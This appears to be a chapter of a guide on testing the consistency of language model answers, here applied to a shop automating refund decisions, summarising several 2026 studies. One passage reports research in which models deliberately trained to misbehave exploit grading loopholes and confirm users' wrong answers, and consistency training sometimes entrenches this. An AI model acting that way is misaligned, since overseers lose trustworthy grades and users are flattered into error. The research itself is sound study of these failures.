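Chen and Li compared Jev 1.13 with Kev, a decision model that anyone can download, and with the small chat model Qwen3.5-4B before and after its final training.

| | Jev | Kev | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between formats | 0.194 | 0.063 | 0.214 | 0.113 |
| Average violation for a claim and its denial | 0.093 | 0.506 | 0.116 | 0.800 |
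| Average error of the two formats | 0.186 | 0.294 | 0.257 | 0.378 |
| Share of that error that the gap proves | 52% | 11% | 42% | 15% |
| Actions that changed with the format | 32.8% | 14.9% | 0% | 34.2% |

Kev looks best if the only check is whether its answers in the two formats agree, but its average error is more than 1.5 times Jev's. The version of Qwen from before its final training never changed its action because it was never confident enough to answer.

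Comparing claims with their denials gave a different result, and happened to rank the four models in the same order as their errors. A bias toward answering yes would explain why this check caught errors that the format comparison missed, since such a bias makes answers to a claim and its denial inconsistent but barely affects the gap between two versions of one question. For Qwen after its final training, the probabilities of a claim and its denial summed to 1.80 on average instead of 1, so the average error on those pairs was at least 0.40. The gap between formats shows only that the average error was at least 0.056. Chen and Li did not establish the cause, but swapping the order and labels of "yes" and "no" cut the violation from 0.80 to 0.44, so the presentation of the options accounts for some of it. Four models are too few to show that one check is generally better, but it still makes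 sense to choose checks in which a model's likely errors would make its answers inconsistent.

Which model is more accurate also depends on the question. When the models had to divide their probability among all the categories in a world, Kev's error was smaller than Jev's (0.235 against 0.268, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences), though each had the smaller error in four of the eight kinds of world.

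Disagreement between formats was an unreliable guide to which cases to trust. Chen and Li had the software answer the half of the cases in which the formats agreed best and pass on the rest. For Jev, this gave a loss of 0.173 per case, compared with 0.179 for answering the half with the highest confidence and 0.223 for a random half. For Kev, choosing by agreement gave a loss of 0.258, slightly more than choosing at random. Passing on every case would have given a loss of only 0.10.

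The disagreement also did not show which format was better. When the software could pass on any case, Jev's average cost per case was 0.097 with yes/no answers and 0.171 with choice answers. Averaging the two answers gave a cost of 0.099, much lower than the choice format's but slightly higher than the yes/no format's. For Kev, the choice format had the lower cost. A shop that merges several yes/no questions into one choice question should therefore compare both versions on labelled messages.

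The percentages come from worlds that are arithmetic problems, so they may not carry over to real messages from customers. Chen and Li also planned the analysis of how much error the gaps prove after seeing some of the results.

### The consistency dilemma

More consistent models may make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, an ICML paper. In each test, a model is asked to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result has it. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then solves the new question. It is consistent if it picks "none of the above". The tests covered 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack.

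Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared consistency with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions. On a consistency scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a score 0.1 higher went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The association was statistically significant (*p* = 0.036) after accounting for the similarity among answers from the same model.

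One possible explanation is that many of the tests count a model as consistent when it approves its own work. A model that approves everything would score well but also let mistakes through. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Much of the association also came from a single test, in which the model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then judges it. This resembles a common mistake in the medical data, where a model gives roughly the right advice but omits a warning or a follow-up step. The more consistent models may have applied the same lax standard in both cases.

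The study covers ten models and includes no experiment, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. It also measures whether a model's review agrees with its own work, not whether its separate answers are coherent with each other. Still, it weakens the case for choosing a medical model because it agrees with itself.

Repeating a question is an even weaker test of correctness. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older models each scored 300 responses three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. The nine human raters agreed closely with each other, but their average rating had a correlation of only 0.275 with Llama's scores and 0.340 with Qwen's, so the more consistent model was less accurate.

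### How coherent models can also be more accurate

Other studies found that coherence correlates with accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues found a similar tendency on most of their checks. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also cites a study in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts made the forecasts more coherent, though coherence was not a training goal.

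These findings are compatible with the dilemma. For two probabilities of the same event, the squared error splits into two parts:

average squared error = (gap / 2)² + (midpoint − *q*)²

The table applies this to three invented models.

| Model | Gap | Error of the midpoint | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

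A and B have equally good midpoints, but B is more accurate because it is more coherent. C is as coherent as B but has the largest error. Coherence therefore correlates with accuracy when models differ mainly in their gaps. That was probably the case for the stock forecasts, because no model could know much more than the others about the next day's return. In medicine, models differ more in what they know and what they overlook, so coherence is a weaker indicator of accuracy.

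A correlation between consistency and correctness across models also doesn't show which of one model's answers are right. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, the model's consistency on a concept no longer predicted its mistakes (*p* = 0.66). The shop might use coherence as evidence when choosing between models, but it can't conclude that the chosen model's most coherent answers are its best ones.

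### Training models to be consistent

If consistency is desirable, developers could train for it directly. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an ICML paper, argue that they should, because ordinary training scores each answer separately. Suppose one user asks, "MSG is safe, right?" and another asks, "MSG is harmful, right?" A model that agrees with both may earn a good score each time, and the contradiction becomes visible only when someone compares the answers. Pres and colleagues propose to maximise

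ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency score

The consistency score is 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. People often know how two answers should relate without knowing either answer, so training can use questions that have no answer key.

Dragonevskiy gives a theoretical reason to expect that adding ordinary training data won't solve the problem. Suppose half of the writers in the data assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it write casually 70% of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.70 after a formal question and 0.30 after a casual one. Both numbers are correct predictions about the writers, but a user's writing style has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Only training that compares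 the two answers would penalise the gap.

For probabilities, Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as the penalty because it covers every relation in the set at once. It also shrinks gradually as the probabilities become more consistent, so it is useful in training before they are fully consistent. Andrews describes using it alongside other training signals, since a model could avoid the penalty with arbitrary probabilities as long as they were consistent with each other.

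In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training a small model against Dutch books cut the profit a bettor could make from its probabilities for claims and their denials about a hundredfold, but in half the runs the model collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration prevented the collapse without lowering accuracy. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent, but it was also nearly certain on most questions. A model that assigns every claim a probability of 0 or 1, and its denial the opposite, is perfectly coherent no matter how often it is wrong.

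Pres and colleagues note that a model can avoid contradictions by becoming so cautious that it says almost nothing, so they recommend combining consistency with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They also concede that strict consistency might make a model keep the same answer when the context should change it, and that nobody yet knows when the benefits outweigh this drawback.

A more serious objection is that the training can strengthen bad behavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained models to misbehave and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Across all seven, the runs had these results:

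| Behavior | Runs in which it became less common |
| --- | --- |
| Broad misbehavior after training on a narrow set of bad examples | 72% |
| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is graded | 63% |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the behavior is. Loophole-seeking took many forms, whereas agreement with the user followed a fixed pattern of praise and confirmation, which the training reinforced. Training a model on its own outputs without selecting for consistency also reduced the first two behaviors, so consistency doesn't fully explain those improvements.

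The effect also depends on the starting model. In Llama models without instruction training, wrong confirmations rose by 19.8 percentage points on average, but they hardly changed in the instruction-trained versions. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) started from models that already behaved well in general, and improved safety with little loss of capability (*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*). A developer should therefore correct faults that a model shows consistently before training it for consistency, and test for them again afterwards.

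### Consistency where no answer key exists

Nobody can mark a model's answer to "Are insects conscious?" as right or wrong. But insects are invertebrates, so "Some invertebrates are conscious" must be at least as probable as "Insects are conscious." In a post on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld tested whether consistency could replace an answer key for conceptual questions like this.

He used a collection of critiques for which he could measure how well models rank them, so that he could compare consistency with competence. Models wrote 398 slightly reworded critiques, and he approved each one by hand. A consistent judge should give the original and the reworded version the same average score. With *n* scores for each version, he estimated the squared difference between the true averages as

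(difference between the observed averages)² − (variance of the first + variance of the second) / *n*

The subtraction is needed because the observed averages would differ a little by chance even if the true ones were equal. He then divided the result by the variance of the judge's scores across the whole collection. Without this step, a judge that gave every critique the same score would look perfect. The adjustment is not foolproof, because a judge could raise its variance by giving many scores of 0 and 1.

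| Comparison | Correlation between inconsistency and ranking error |
| --- | --- |
| 32 different models | 0.38 (*p* = 0.03) |
| 116 combinations of prompt and randomness setting for GPT-5 Nano | 0.24 (*p* = 0.01) |
| 105 variants of a judge using Claude 3 Haiku | 0.03 (*p* = 0.78) |

The first result excludes one extremely inconsistent model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which is not statistically significant. The GPT-5 Nano result matters more for training because it compares versions of one model that a developer could choose between. But a correlation of 0.24 means differences in consistency account for only about 6% of the variation in ranking error. Oesterheld considers the link real but weak, and leaves open whether more questions and samples would make it useful. For now, choosing the most consistent prompt would be a poor way to find the most competent one.

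### Accepting a question set

Before the shop lets software act on the answers, it should decide what result would be good enough and test the whole system, including any repairs, on labelled messages. Chen and Li set a strict standard before they collected Jev's answers. At least 99.5% of responses had to be usable, and the pass rate had to be at least 95% for each of nine relations, even at the lower end of its margin of error. Answers passed a relation if their probabilities missed it by no more than 0.05, or 0.02 for exact repeats. Jev failed the standard, as did the other three models when Chen and Li later applied it to them.

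The shop needs accuracy figures next to its consistency figures, because a useless model can do well on one measure at a time:

| Measure | How a useless model could score well | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-level consistency | Answer "unknown" every time | Share of "unknown" answers |
| Arbitrage profit | Give every message the same coherent probabilities | Brier score, compared with that of constant probabilities |
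| Accuracy on answered messages | Answer only the easiest messages | Share of messages answered |

Suppose 40% of customers want a full refund, 20% a partial one and 40% none. A program that ignores the message and always gives "refund" 0.60, "full" 0.40, "partial" 0.20 and "no refund" 0.40 is fully coherent and has a Brier score of 0.22. A model with a worse score is less useful than the program, however coherent it is. The shop should also report how many messages had all four answers right and what the wrong actions cost.

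A person should review messages whose incoherence exceeds the limit for noise, and those with an "unknown" that leaves the software unable to act. For the rest, the shop can compare costs. If reading a message costs $1 and a wrong action costs $20, a person should read every message with more than a 5% chance of a wrong action. The shop has to estimate that chance from labelled messages, because the model's probabilities may be badly calibrated. Before using disagreement between formats to select messages, the shop should also check whether it finds more errors than low confidence does, because this varied so much between Jev and Kev.

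The shop should also have a person review a random sample of the messages that pass the consistency checks, because errors that cause no inconsistency appear only there. If the person reads 300 and finds no mistakes, the error rate among these messages is probably below 1%, since at a rate of 1% a sample of 300 would be free of errors only about 5% of the time.

A consistency check that finds no contradictions does not justify raising the probability of an answer or skipping the random sample. The check also does not cover questions that have no logical link to the others, such as whether the customer is angry. The shop should repeat the acceptance test whenever it changes the model, the wording or the refund policy, and when customers start writing about something new, such as a product recall.
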